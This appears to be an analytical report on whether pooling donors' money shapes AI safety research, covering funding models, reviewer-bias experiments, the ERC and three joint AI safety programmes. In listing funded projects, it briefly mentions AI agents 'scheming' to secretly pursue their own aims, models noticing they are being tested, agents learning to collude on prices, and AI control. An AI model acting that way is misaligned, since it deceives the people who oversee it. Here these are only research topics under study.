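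The 30% displacement rate may be too high for N. Outside funders were spending only US$10 million on it, so they could not withdraw US$18.5 million unless that included money they would have added later. If they withdrew all US$10 million, displacement would be 16% of the pool's money and US$41.2 million would pay for new work. Displacement is more limited for a neglected problem because other funders have little money to withdraw.

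To measure what pooling achieved, we also have to subtract the new work the donors would have funded without it. The three donors would have spent US$20 million on N themselves, which would have paid for US$11.2 million of new work if the same share had been lost. The pool therefore added about US$23.2 million of new work, a little over a third of the US$61.5 million that would appear in its annual report.

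These figures don't account for what happens when the grants end. If researchers return to their old subjects after four or five years, as they did at the NIH, the fund will have to keep paying them or find researchers who want to stay with the new subject.

### What may differ in AI safety

AI safety is a young field, and many of its researchers are students or people changing career through training programmes. Evidence from other fields suggests that this should make it easier for funding to change what gets studied. Money for energy research seems to have brought in doctoral students, and the agency that looked for newcomers moved scientists furthest from their earlier subjects. In the doctoral admissions study, newcomers needed someone in the field to vouch for them, so a fund might have to pay experienced researchers to supervise as well as paying the newcomers. But none of these studies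 covered AI safety, and a field can grow quickly while most of its newcomers work on the same few subjects.

Changing subject may also cost less in AI than in biomedicine, because a researcher who moves from making models more accurate to testing them for deception can keep using the same programming tools and often the same computers. But nobody has repeated Myers's calculation for computer science. Some safety work also requires access to a company's most advanced models, which a grant cannot always buy.

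AI researchers can change subject fairly easily, but they can probably relabel existing work easily too. Research on making an AI system reliable can serve safety, commerce or both, and an applicant can honestly describe it either way. AI tools may also make it quicker to rewrite an old proposal for a new call. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (2026) found that wording typical of AI had become more common in funded grants at the National Science Foundation, the NIH and Britain's main research funder. At the National Science Foundation, computer science was among the areas with the largest increases. But scientists who use AI to polish their English would produce the same kind of wording, so a link with relabelling is still conjecture.

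As of 2026, AI systems also do part of the research, such as writing code and running experiments. They could make switching subjects easier by supplying skills a researcher lacks. A security specialist could then try an interpretability project without first spending a year learning the field's methods, though learning to judge which projects are worth doing may still take a year. These effects are conjecture, because the studies of themed calls cover grants from before such systems existed.

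If AI agents do more of the research, so that more of a grant goes on computing and less on salaries, a fund could expand work on a subject within weeks without persuading anyone to change career. But the work could also stop as soon as the money did, whereas a doctoral student who enters a neglected subject may stay in it for decades.

Displacement is the hardest of these effects to predict, because AI companies can move staff and computing between problems without announcing it. A company might drop work on a problem once a public fund supports it, or it might use the fund's results and hire the people who produced them. There are no published estimates of either response. A new fund could at least ask companies what they are spending on a problem before it calls for proposals, and again two years later.

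## Whether deciding together favours consensus

The entrenchment argument's second premise is that joint decisions favour what most people already endorse, and its third is that one large fund reduces variety across a field. Either can be true without the other, though people often treat them as a single claim. A cautious committee does little harm to variety if applicants can go to twenty other committees with different tastes. A programme director who controls all the money in a field may fund strange ideas but still exclude every idea she dislikes.

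### Why a field may need approaches that most people doubt

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether scientists who each choose sensibly can choose badly as a group. He imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and have two methods to try. They all agree that one method is more likely to work, so they all use it, and if it fails, nobody finds the structure.

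He then worked out how a planner who controlled all N chemists would divide them. Suppose that n chemists have a chance p × (1 − e^(−kn)) of succeeding with a method, where p is the highest chance the method could ever reach and k measures how quickly extra people help. For simplicity, at most one method can work. The best number of chemists for method I is then

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

In an invented example with 100 chemists, k = 0.05, p₁ = 60% and p₂ = 30%, the planner should put 57 chemists on method I and 43 on method II. This gives an 83% chance that someone finds the structure, compared with 60% if all 100 used method I. But with only ten chemists, all of them should use method I.

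Dividing people between methods can also be a mistake in a larger field. Kitcher considered methods that make little progress until enough people are working on them. If each method needs the entire workforce to realise its potential, the planner should put everyone on the better one. A fund that spreads its money thinly over many such methods may get nothing from any of them.

Kitcher's historical examples include one stubborn minority that was right and one that was wrong. In the 1920s and 1930s a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift even though physics seemed to rule it out. In the 1790s Joseph Priestley was one of the last chemists to defend phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from burning materials. Kitcher thought it was no bad thing for chemistry that a few people gave the losing theory every chance to succeed.

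Scientists may spread across different approaches without a planner. Science's priority rule rewards the first person to make a discovery at the expense of everyone else working on it, according to philosopher Michael Strevens's 2003 abstract on PhilArchive. Someone who joins a crowded approach has little chance of being first, so a less promising approach with fewer rivals can be a better choice. However, Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models changed the results, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*. The incentive also works only if somebody will pay for the less crowded approach.

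Agreeing too early is a related danger. Suppose a new treatment is slightly better than the old one, but by bad luck the first few trials go poorly. If every doctor hears about them at once, all may return to the old treatment, and nobody will collect the data to correct the mistake. Zollman (2007) simulated this kind of problem in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*. In some situations, a community was more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results, though it took longer to reach an answer.

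In a 2010 paper quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman added that disagreement should last long enough to stop people discarding theories too quickly, but not so long that they never agree. Either withholding information or starting with strong opinions helps, but doing both makes the disagreement last too long. Other modellers have since argued that restricting communication is poor advice for real scientists. A pooled fund could instead keep a small budget for an approach after its first disappointing results, without hiding those results.

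### A simulation of funding by panel and by lottery

In these early models, scientists choose their own projects. The simulation in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (Avin, 2019) adds a central funder that decides which projects happen.

1. The computer draws a grid on which each square is a possible project and neighbouring squares are similar projects. Hills at random places give each square a height, which stands for the value of the project's results. A grid of 100 × 100 has 10,000 projects, which Avin thought was, if anything, too few for a broad topic such as the search for new cancer therapies.
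2. Scientists start on random squares, one for every 200 squares, with grants that last two to seven years.
3. When a grant ends, the scientist adds the value of the square to the field's total and proposes the most valuable project in the immediate neighbourhood.
4. Each year the funder chooses among these scientists and a group of newcomers, who propose projects on random squares. About one applicant in five succeeds, and the others leave the field.
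5. After 50 simulated years, Avin compares the totals under different funding rules.

The value of projects changes as the scientists work. A project's value drops to zero once it is finished, because nobody can make the same discovery twice. A major discovery, worth more than 70% of the highest value on the grid, also reduces the value of similar projects nearby and raises a new hill at a random place, as a breakthrough might open up a new line of research.

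In Avin's model, a review panel can judge only proposals within two squares of past or present projects. It rejects the rest and funds the most valuable of those it can judge. A lottery ignores value. A mixed rule, which he called "triage", awards half the grants to the panel's choices and the other half by lottery among proposals the panel cannot judge. He also included an imaginary funder that knows the value of every project.

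On grids of 100 × 100 or more, with all three kinds of change operating, the lottery and the mixed rule did much better than the panel. On large grids they did about as well as the all-knowing funder. The panel kept funding people close to earlier successes, where scientists had already made the main discoveries, while new hills rose in places its reviewers could not see. The panel did better when Avin let reviewers see further, but the mixed rule stayed ahead even when reviewers could see four or five squares.

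The simulation favours lotteries by placing newcomers on random squares, so a rule that replaces people often will automatically bring in new ideas. Real newcomers have usually trained in an existing laboratory. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, changed this assumption and added "baseline funding", which gives every scientist a small equal grant. When few newcomers came from other disciplines, competitive grants clearly worked better combined with baseline funding than with a lottery. When many did, the two combinations performed about equally well.

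Sakamoto assumed that half the money buys half the research, however small the grant. This assumption favours baseline funding, and he acknowledged that a very small grant might pay for no research at all. *A mid-level approach to modeling scientific communities* (2018) used data on publications and peer review to make a similar model more realistic, and found that lotteries did about as well as perfect selection.

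The Avin and Sakamoto models both assume that all scientists are equally able, which removes one of the best reasons for having a panel. The models are a good reason to give some money to people a panel would not choose, but they can't be used to work out how much. In *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, Avin (2018) described the models as fairly abstract.

### How reviewers score novel proposals

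Avin's panel does badly because it cannot judge unfamiliar work. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested how real reviewers treat such work. They ran a grant competition on hormone-related disease at an American medical school and gave each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 proposals, chosen at random. The reviewers worked separately, did not know who had written the proposals, and scored each one from 1 to 10.

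A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical subject terms. Boudreau and colleagues then ranked the proposals by the share of term pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty. The penalty for novelty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. A straight-line estimate put the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel, but a straight line fits this pattern poorly.

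So reviewers liked some novelty but disliked a lot of it. The reviewers may have been right, since Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel projects have worse prospects. They also could not vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else the same, so they controlled statistically for other differences, such as the applicant's publications.

Avin used this experiment to justify the two-square limit in his simulation, taking proposals with more than 70% new terms to be almost impossible to fund. But Boudreau and colleagues' scale ranks proposals against each other, so a proposal at the 70th percentile can have far fewer than 70% new terms. The two-square limit is therefore closer to a guess than a measurement, and the lottery's advantage in the simulation depends on it.

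Reviewers in the experiment also gave lower scores when they knew a subject well, with the closest specialists scoring a proposal about one point lower than the reviewers furthest from its subject. This is some evidence against the worry that experts favour their own field, although judging a rival's proposal is different from saying which fields deserve more money. If a fund compares proposals from several fields, a proposal reviewed by experts may lose to one whose reviewers knew too little to find its faults.

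These reviewers worked alone, so the experiment shows individual scientists' preferences, not the effect of deciding together. A single donor who relied on the same reviewers would get the same bias.

### What changes when reviewers see one another's scores

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing joint decisions. In two medical grant competitions, 369 reviewers first scored proposals independently. The experimenters then showed most of them a range of invented scores, presented as coming from other reviewers, and let them change their own.

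On average, reviewers who saw lower scores reduced their own by 0.73 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.46. Lane and colleagues concluded that criticism influences reviewers more than praise does. In their explanations, reviewers in the second competition who had seen lower scores wrote more about a proposal's faults. Those who had seen similar or higher scores more often said they trusted their own judgement or agreed with the others.

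The difference is less certain than these averages suggest. Reviewers who had given very high scores never saw higher ones, and those who had given very low scores never saw lower ones. Reviewers who had given middling scores could have seen either. In the simplest comparison, they changed their scores by almost the same amount in each case, lowering them by 0.63 points after seeing lower scores and raising them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones. The gap was larger (0.91 against 0.51) when Lane and colleagues compared different reviews by the same person.

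Sharing scores had a large effect on who won. In 160 cases, the invented scores shown to reviewers matched the other reviewers' actual scores. In those cases, 40 reviewers lowered their scores and 14 raised them. With the revised scores, four of the top ten proposals in one competition and two of the top five in the other would have lost their places.

But the experiment did not show that the new winners were more conventional. Lane and colleagues defined a conservative choice as a proposal with few weaknesses, and did not measure how risky the projects were or what became of them. An unusual proposal may well have more visible weaknesses, because nobody has worked out the details yet, but a careless conventional one has them too.

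Sharing scores also brought reviewers' judgements closer together. A fund that wants to find ideas that experts strongly disagree about should therefore record their scores before they talk.

Some of the caution comes from how funding agencies combine reviewers' scores. They usually rank proposals by average score, and Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that this works against novel ideas because they rarely get consistently high ratings. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's averaged recommender fits this argument, since it gave nothing to most grants that only one track supported. An agency could change how it combines scores and keep the same reviewers.

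Luck weakens the bias somewhat. *Silicon Reviewers*, by Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj, reports that reviewers agree with one another only slightly more than they would by chance, and that different reviewers would reverse a quarter of funding decisions. Sakamoto cites an Australian study that simulated 1,000 alternative panels by resampling reviewers' scores. Of the 620 proposals that had won funding, only 255 won every time. An unusual proposal can therefore succeed if it happens to reach sympathetic reviewers, and it has more chances if its author can apply to several funders.

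Renganathan and colleagues propose training AI agents on past reviews to imitate a panel, then using them to test different funding rules. These tests could show cheaply whether a new rule would pick different proposals, but not whether those proposals deserved the money, because the records contain no results from unfunded projects.

### The European Research Council

The European Research Council (ERC) is a pooled fund that the European Union established in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. Member states pay for it jointly through the EU budget, and panels of scientists choose the projects.

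In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) measured European Research Council applicants' willingness to take risks by the novelty of their earlier publications. According to the passages quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new study of the European Research Council* (2022), applicants with a history of risky research were less likely to win grants than others, especially early in their careers. The same was true among applicants who had also published high-gain work, so a lack of past success does not seem to explain the penalty.

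This measure describes the applicant, not the proposal. A scientist with an adventurous record may have proposed something safe or written a poor application. Still, the result is awkward for a fund whose purpose was to back such people. Reinhilde Veugelers served on the ERC's scientific council from 2013 to 2018, and the ERC provided the data.

Winning a grant did not lead senior scientists to take noticeably more risks. Early-career winners did take more risks afterwards, but only compared with applicants who had failed at the second stage. Perhaps a long and generous grant makes risk-taking easier for people who have not yet settled into a line of work.

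A reply in Science|Business defended the panels and gave examples of successful projects, including a network that ERC grantees set up to build a prototype quantum internet. These examples show that the panels funded some ambitious research, but not how much they rejected. The reply also noted that the analysis covered 2007–13, and the panels may have changed since then.

National funders seem to have the same problem. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021) studied applications to a large Swiss programme and found that scientists with novel work were more likely to apply, but got lower ratings and were less likely to win funding. A policy brief from the Research Council of Norway cites similar findings about its own reviewers. This suggests that the penalty comes from how panels judge proposals and has little to do with how many governments provide the money.

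Pooling could still make the penalty worse indirectly, because a large international fund attracts more applications than a small one. The ERC's panels had so many proposals that they took shortcuts, according to Science|Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim to back “high risk” proposals*. A reviewer in a hurry will probably rely on an applicant's reputation or on familiar methods. The Norwegian brief recommends giving panels a lighter workload, choosing more varied members and teaching them about the bias against novelty.

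### Lotteries, golden tickets and judging finished work

Some funders have tried to reduce the panel's influence by awarding research grants partly by lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first to do this, in 2013, and funders in Canada, Switzerland, Germany, Britain and Austria have followed. Reviewers normally remove unsuitable proposals first, and the funder draws lots among some or all of the rest.

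Applicants spent as long preparing proposals for lotteries as they had before, according to a 2020 survey that Sakamoto cites. Supporters had hoped that lotteries would save time, since an applicant who only has to pass a basic check should not need to write as detailed a proposal. Applicants may have felt that a thin proposal would not pass the check.

How much a lottery helps unusual work depends on that first stage. Suppose 80 conventional proposals and 20 very novel ones compete for ten grants. If reviewers let through 40 of the conventional proposals and five of the novel ones, the novel ones will win 1.1 grants on average. If reviewers reject only the plainly unworkable proposals and let through 64 conventional and 16 novel ones, the novel ones will win two on average.

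One advantage of a lottery for a pooled fund is that no donor can influence the result. But donors would have to explain to taxpayers or trustees why chance had picked the winners, and few groups would keep their funding for long. In Avin's simulation, renewals were much rarer under a lottery than under a panel. That helped the simulated field find new ideas, but he left out the skills and equipment that a real group builds up and would lose when its funding ended.

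Another method is to give each reviewer a "golden ticket", the right to fund one proposal whatever the others think. Denmark's Villum Foundation and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation have used versions of it. Unlike a lottery, a golden ticket requires at least one informed person to believe in the project. That person may be mistaken or favour a friend, so funders normally hide applicants' names or bar reviewers from supporting colleagues. A pooled fund would have to give the tickets to independent reviewers, because a ticket held by a donor's representative would amount to an earmark.

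Funders could test either method by following the projects that a panel would have rejected and comparing their results with those of the panel's own choices. This would be easy if funders kept every reviewer's original scores.

A third possibility is to reward research after it is done. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) argues that reviewing finished work encourages risk-taking, because a scientist who privately expects a surprising result does not have to convince a panel in advance. A fund could base grant renewals on what scientists found, even if they had abandoned their original plan. It would still have to choose the first grants some other way, because most scientists cannot work for years without pay.

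### One large fund or many small ones

A committee's caution and the number of funds separately affect whether an unusual proposal is funded. Suppose that one qualified reviewer in ten would support a particular unusual proposal, and that reviewers form their opinions independently. The table gives the chance that at least one fund accepts it, assuming every fund has the money and the applicant applies to all of them.

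| Who decides at each fund | One fund | Five separate funds |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of a five-person panel | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| One person | 10% | 41% |

How a fund decides matters more here than how many funds there are. One fund with a single decision-maker is more than twice as likely to accept the proposal as five funds with panels. A large fund that gave golden tickets to five reviewers would have the same 41% chance of accepting it as five separate funders who each decide alone.

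The advantage of having several funds comes from their independence. If all five panels had the same tastes, a proposal that failed at one would fail at the others. Evidence from Switzerland, Norway, the United States and the ERC suggests that scientific reviewers in different places share at least some dislike of very novel work. Separate funders may also copy one another, or refuse to support a group that nobody else has funded.

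In Kitcher's example of the chemists, separate funders can produce less variety than a pool. If five funders each look for the most promising method, all five will pay for method I. The managers of a pooled fund could notice that nobody was paying for method II and put 43% of the money there. To do this, they would have to choose a set of projects that work well together. A panel that ranks proposals one at a time and funds those at the top may give method I everything, as the separate funders did.

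Direct evidence about real fields is scarce. *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt*, a dissertation on the concentration of research funding, found that even basic knowledge of how and why concentration happens was lacking. The ERC studies cannot fill this gap because they examine who won grants, not how many approaches European science pursued. The ERC also operates alongside national funders, so scientists it rejects can often apply elsewhere.

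The size of a fund does not determine the size of its grants, since a large fund can support hundreds of small projects and a small foundation may give everything to one laboratory. Sakamoto cites research suggesting that scientists achieve the most with medium-sized grants, and that existing systems give too much of the money to a few people.

A pooled fund could get much of the variety of separate funders by giving several panels their own budgets and hiding their choices from one another until all had decided. But the panels would still share a mandate and a board. If the board lost its donors or changed its mind about the field, every panel could close in the same year, and a group that had lost its grant from one panel could not apply to another.

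## What jointly funded AI safety programmes have paid for

Groups of AI companies, foundations and government agencies have combined money for AI safety research in three programmes: the Alignment Project, the AI Safety Fund, and a 2026 call for research on how AI systems behave when many interact. Together the three have offered roughly US$56 million since 2023. Coefficient Giving, a single philanthropic funder, committed more than six times as much in August 2026 alone. The joint programmes are probably too small to have changed the direction of the whole field, but their documents show how donors to AI safety share decisions and how much control they keep.

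### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies how to make them safe, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its first partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British research agencies, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, and two companies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic and venture funders joined, which brought the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and almost half of the new money.

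Some contributors to the Alignment Project kept control of their own share. The research institute CIFAR, which runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, offered up to C$1 million for Canadian research only. Four Canadian projects each receive up to C$165,000 a year from CIFAR (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria. The project is therefore closer to a joint call for proposals, with shared screening and partly separate budgets, than to CGIAR's Window 1.

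OpenAI seems to have kept less control than Canada did. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's grant would not influence the selection process and would only let UK AISI fund more of the projects that had already passed review. If so, OpenAI could not have influenced this round. It might still affect a later one, because if UK AISI hopes for another £5.6 million, it has a reason to choose subjects the company likes.

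### How 800 applications became 60 grants

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Applicants first sent a short outline, which UK AISI's "research sponsors" judged on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the strength of the team. UK AISI shortlisted 101 applicants, and the sponsors spent a few weeks helping them improve their plans. A separate panel then assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. The 60 winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

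UK AISI's own sponsors judged the first stage, which eliminated about seven in eight applications. An independent panel reviewed the rest at the second stage, which eliminated only two in five of them, so the sponsors did most of the choosing. The timetable gave the sponsors one week between the deadline and the results. With more than 800 outlines to read, they may have needed shortcuts like those at the European Research Council.

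An application had to pass all five criteria, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). That rule works against uneven proposals, since a very original idea from a team with no relevant record would fail where a fairly original one from an experienced team would pass.

UK AISI invited researchers "who may have never considered this topic before", but it would not pay for training because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. Like most large funders, the Alignment Project did not pay researchers simply to change direction. Newcomers therefore needed skills that suited the problem, as some economists and mathematicians have. PhD students could join a project but could not lead one unless the university employed them.

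### The agenda and the winners

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists eleven research areas. Five are mainly theoretical: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. The rest include interpretability, cognitive science, test design, and "AI control", which aims to stop an AI system doing harm even if it tries to. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that "the AI safety community currently underrates".

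This agenda went against expert opinion, since the researchers O'Brien and colleagues surveyed had preferred evaluation to theory. The forum post *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* called it "surprisingly theoretical / broad". Donors looking for common ground might never have chosen it. But UK AISI led the programme, so its researchers could make an unusual choice, as a programme director at DARPA can, and the other donors then paid for it.

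The agenda also reflects what those researchers already worked on. UK AISI acknowledged that it had described some areas in more detail because its own teams or their collaborators had focused on them, and that many of the alignment questions concerned debate. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a less capable judge can find the right answer. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist at the launch, had co-written the 2018 paper that proposed the method. UK AISI accepted proposals on other subjects and planned to expand the less detailed parts of the agenda, but a research group that already favoured one method had largely decided which subjects counted as underrated.

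UK AISI's announcement gives the winners' fields but not the number of winners who were new to alignment. It describes three projects in detail. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more, and the Canadian AI institute Amii (2026) describes another two. The Toulouse School of Economics announced one in *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), and the ELLIS Institute (2026), which does AI research in Germany, announced another. The table lists these nine projects, with approximate matches to the agenda in the last column.

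| Project leaders | Main field | Subject | Closest area in the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Economics | Rules and incentives for controlling AI systems | Economic and game theory |
| Smolin and Dworczak | Economics | Trust between people and AI systems with different aims | Economic and game theory |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | Physics | Making the results of AI training easier to predict | Learning theory |
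| Van Roy | Engineering | A mathematical model of how training produces misaligned AI | Learning theory |
| Jiang | Statistics | Measuring rare failures of language models | Probabilistic methods |
| Kong | Statistics | Correcting bad behaviour that emerges during use | Post-training methods |
| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari | Statistics and engineering | Data that reflect people's honest preferences | Post-training methods |
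| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | AI | Models' ability to notice that they are being tested | Design of tests |
| LawZero (a non-profit) | AI safety | An AI system that explains and checks claims without pursuing goals | No close match |

The nine awards in this group follow the agenda closely, and five fall under its theoretical areas. Seven of the teams are based in disciplines other than AI, but fewer than seven are newcomers. Jiang and Kong hold Canadian research chairs in AI, and Van Roy has long studied how machines learn by trial and error. Only the two teams of economists clearly come from a field new to alignment. The group is also unrepresentative, because UK AISI chose its three examples to show the programme's range. A proper count would compare all 60 teams' earlier publications with their new projects.

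The award to LawZero involves an apparent conflict of interest, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the outside experts who UK AISI says will guide the programme's direction and research focus. The advisers may have had no part in choosing grants, and UK AISI promised to take conflicts of interest into account from the first stage. In a small field, the people best able to advise a fund will often be those most likely to apply to it.

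### What the winners would have done otherwise

UK AISI's three examples differ in how much the grants seem to have changed what was studied. LawZero was already building the system that its grant supports, so the money probably let it do more of the same work. Silverstein had helped to develop the training method that her project will test. The grant may have brought that method into alignment research, or it may have paid for experiments she would have run anyway, plus a few more on safety. The economists Bergemann and Morris are the most convincing case of a change of direction. In its agenda, UK AISI had suggested using their earlier research on designing rules that still work when the designer knows little about the players, and they then won a grant to apply such tools to AI.

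The Challenge Fund, another UK AISI programme, gives up to £200,000 per project for work on AI security. UK AISI's *Grants* asks applicants to the fund for research that would not happen without the money. The Alignment Project's five criteria include no such condition. The condition would be a weak safeguard against funding work that would happen anyway, because an applicant can easily promise that a project depends on the grant and a reviewer can rarely check.

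Comparing the winners with the 41 shortlisted applicants who did not win would be a much better test. UK AISI could follow both groups' publications for several years, as Mancuso and Broström did in Sweden, and see whether the winners moved further into alignment. Both groups received help from the research sponsors, so the comparison would measure the effect of the money more than that of the call. Nobody has yet made such a comparison for any of the three joint programmes, so it is still unclear how far they have changed what researchers study.

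Applications closed in September 2025, and UK AISI announced the increase from £15 million to £27 million the following February, so the extra money can't have attracted any of the applicants. It paid for more of the proposals already submitted. At an average of £450,000 per project, £15 million would have covered about 33 projects instead of 60. Some of the other 27 might have found other funding, and the rest might have been abandoned.

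The Canadian contribution probably changed what safety research was done more than how much. The money came from an existing programme for Canadian AI safety research, which would presumably have spent it on another safety project.

### The missing second round

In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* also told applicants to expect one. The programme's main page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, later said that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although UK AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

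A gap between funding rounds matters more for newcomers than for established safety researchers. An economist whose alignment grant ends can go back to economics, where she already has colleagues and a reputation, as winners of themed grants elsewhere gradually returned to their old subjects. The Alignment Project recommended that projects last six months to two years, so its first winners may need more money before there is a second round. A gap also gives researchers who spent weeks on an unsuccessful proposal less reason to keep developing the idea.

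The programme's structure may have made this more likely. CGIAR and Gavi have permanent staff, and their donors renew contributions on a regular cycle. The Alignment Project depends on an institute that also runs its own research and several other grant schemes, and its partners have not publicly committed to funding a later round.

### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023. Its contributors are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other American foundations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum is an industry association that those four companies founded. The fund has a little over US$10 million and has made two rounds of grants.

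In the second round, 11 of more than 100 applicants shared over US$5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's December 2025 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The calls for proposals, issued about a year earlier, covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content such as AI-generated images.

Judging by their titles, seven of the 11 projects mainly measure what AI systems can do or how easily they fail. SecureBio, for example, is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could lead to large-scale harm, and a team at the University of Illinois is assessing the hacking risks of agents that can operate a computer. The other four concern oversight, the detection of dangerous proteins, and the behaviour of groups of AI systems. In one of these, Apollo Research is developing monitors for "scheming", in which an AI agent secretly pursues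 its own aims.

The pattern fits the fund's stated purpose, which includes independent, standardised evaluation of advanced models. It also fits what the experts in O'Brien and colleagues' study already favoured. The AI Safety Fund therefore seems to fit the entrenchment argument better than the Alignment Project does. But the companies had a reason to want outsiders to do this work. A test that a company designs for its own model is less credible than one from a university, so paying an independent group serves the public as well as the company.

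Tallinn's other priorities hint at what joint funding leaves out. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists several kinds of restriction on AI that he wants to support, including speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. None of the 11 grants has such restrictions as its stated subject. Companies that would have to obey the restrictions are unlikely to choose work on them for a joint fund, although a fund for technical research might have left it out even without company money. Contributing to the AI Safety Fund does not prevent Tallinn from supporting such work through his own grants.

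The fund was a minor source of money for at least one grantee, FAR.AI, which won a grant in the second round, when grants averaged around US$455,000. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that it also obtained over US$30 million in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others. FAR.AI could probably have paid for the study the grant funded from its other income if it had thought the subject important enough. A small university such as Morgan State, which won a grant to compare people's cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, probably had fewer alternatives.

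The fund also changed managers. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran it until announcing its closure in June 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, then took over. The Forum now manages money that foundations gave to study its members' products. This doesn't show that the companies have influenced any grant, and the fund had issued the second round's calls before the change. But researchers who want to study an embarrassing flaw in a member's model might now hesitate to apply. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that remove "urgent bottlenecks", so open-ended projects have little chance of being funded.

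### A call for research on interacting AI systems

In June 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google.org and ARIA (a British government agency for ambitious research) offered up to US$10 million for research on the harm that AI agents from different companies may cause together when they trade, negotiate or share information. For example, agents that set prices might learn to collude, or a mistake could spread from one agent to the next. Most safety testing would not reveal such harm because testers usually examine one model at a time.

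Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) names four priorities:

1. simulated markets and organisations in which researchers can study many agents at once
2. how abilities and failures emerge in groups of agents
3. the security of the systems that agents use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments
4. ways to monitor large groups of agents and limit the harm they do.

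Safety among interacting AI agents is a good candidate for a neglected problem, because each company can improve its own agent but none is responsible for how all the agents behave together. The experts consulted by O'Brien and colleagues ranked this kind of work highly. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funders expect the market to solve some of these problems and want to pay for the others. One of their selection criteria is whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. Of the three programmes' published criteria, this one comes closest to a gap-filling rule. Reviewers can judge it from the subject itself, which is easier than guessing what an applicant would do without a grant.

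However, some of the US$10 million would probably have gone to this subject without the joint call. Three of the funders had published papers that inspired it. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* already lists work on multi-agent safety through the mathematics of games and on privacy in multi-agent systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded related research for several years, including a project on how AI agents can learn to cooperate when their interests partly conflict. But a joint call with a large company's name on it may reach researchers who had never heard of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

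The money isn't fully pooled either. The sponsors consider applications together, but a "specific party or parties" then pay for each project and may add their own conditions. Schmidt Sciences, for instance, lets universities spend no more than 10% of a grant on their general costs. In this respect the call resembles Lightcone Commons.

Google stands to gain from some of this research, especially on identity and reputation systems, which any company selling AI agents will need. The funders limited that advantage by barring for-profit companies from leading projects, though companies may join as partners. Earlier evidence on company sponsors suggests that more money will go to these systems than to studies of the harm that Google's own agents do to others. The funders planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026, and readers can check this prediction by sorting them by the four priorities.

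### One donor outspends all three

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives away money that comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2024 it committed US$168 million to technical AI safety, AI security and building the field, and in 2025 it committed US$351 million. In 2026 it was on course to commit more than US$1 billion, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The table compares these commitments with the joint programmes.

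| Programme or grant | Amount (US$ million) | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, since 2023 | a little over 10 | Several |
| Multi-agent call, 2026 | up to 10 | Several |
| Alignment Project, first round | about 36 | Several |
| Epoch AI (data on AI progress), over three years | 68 | Coefficient Giving |
| Redwood Research (AI control), over two years | more than 70 | Coefficient Giving |
| Resolution (alignment) | 160 | Coefficient Giving |
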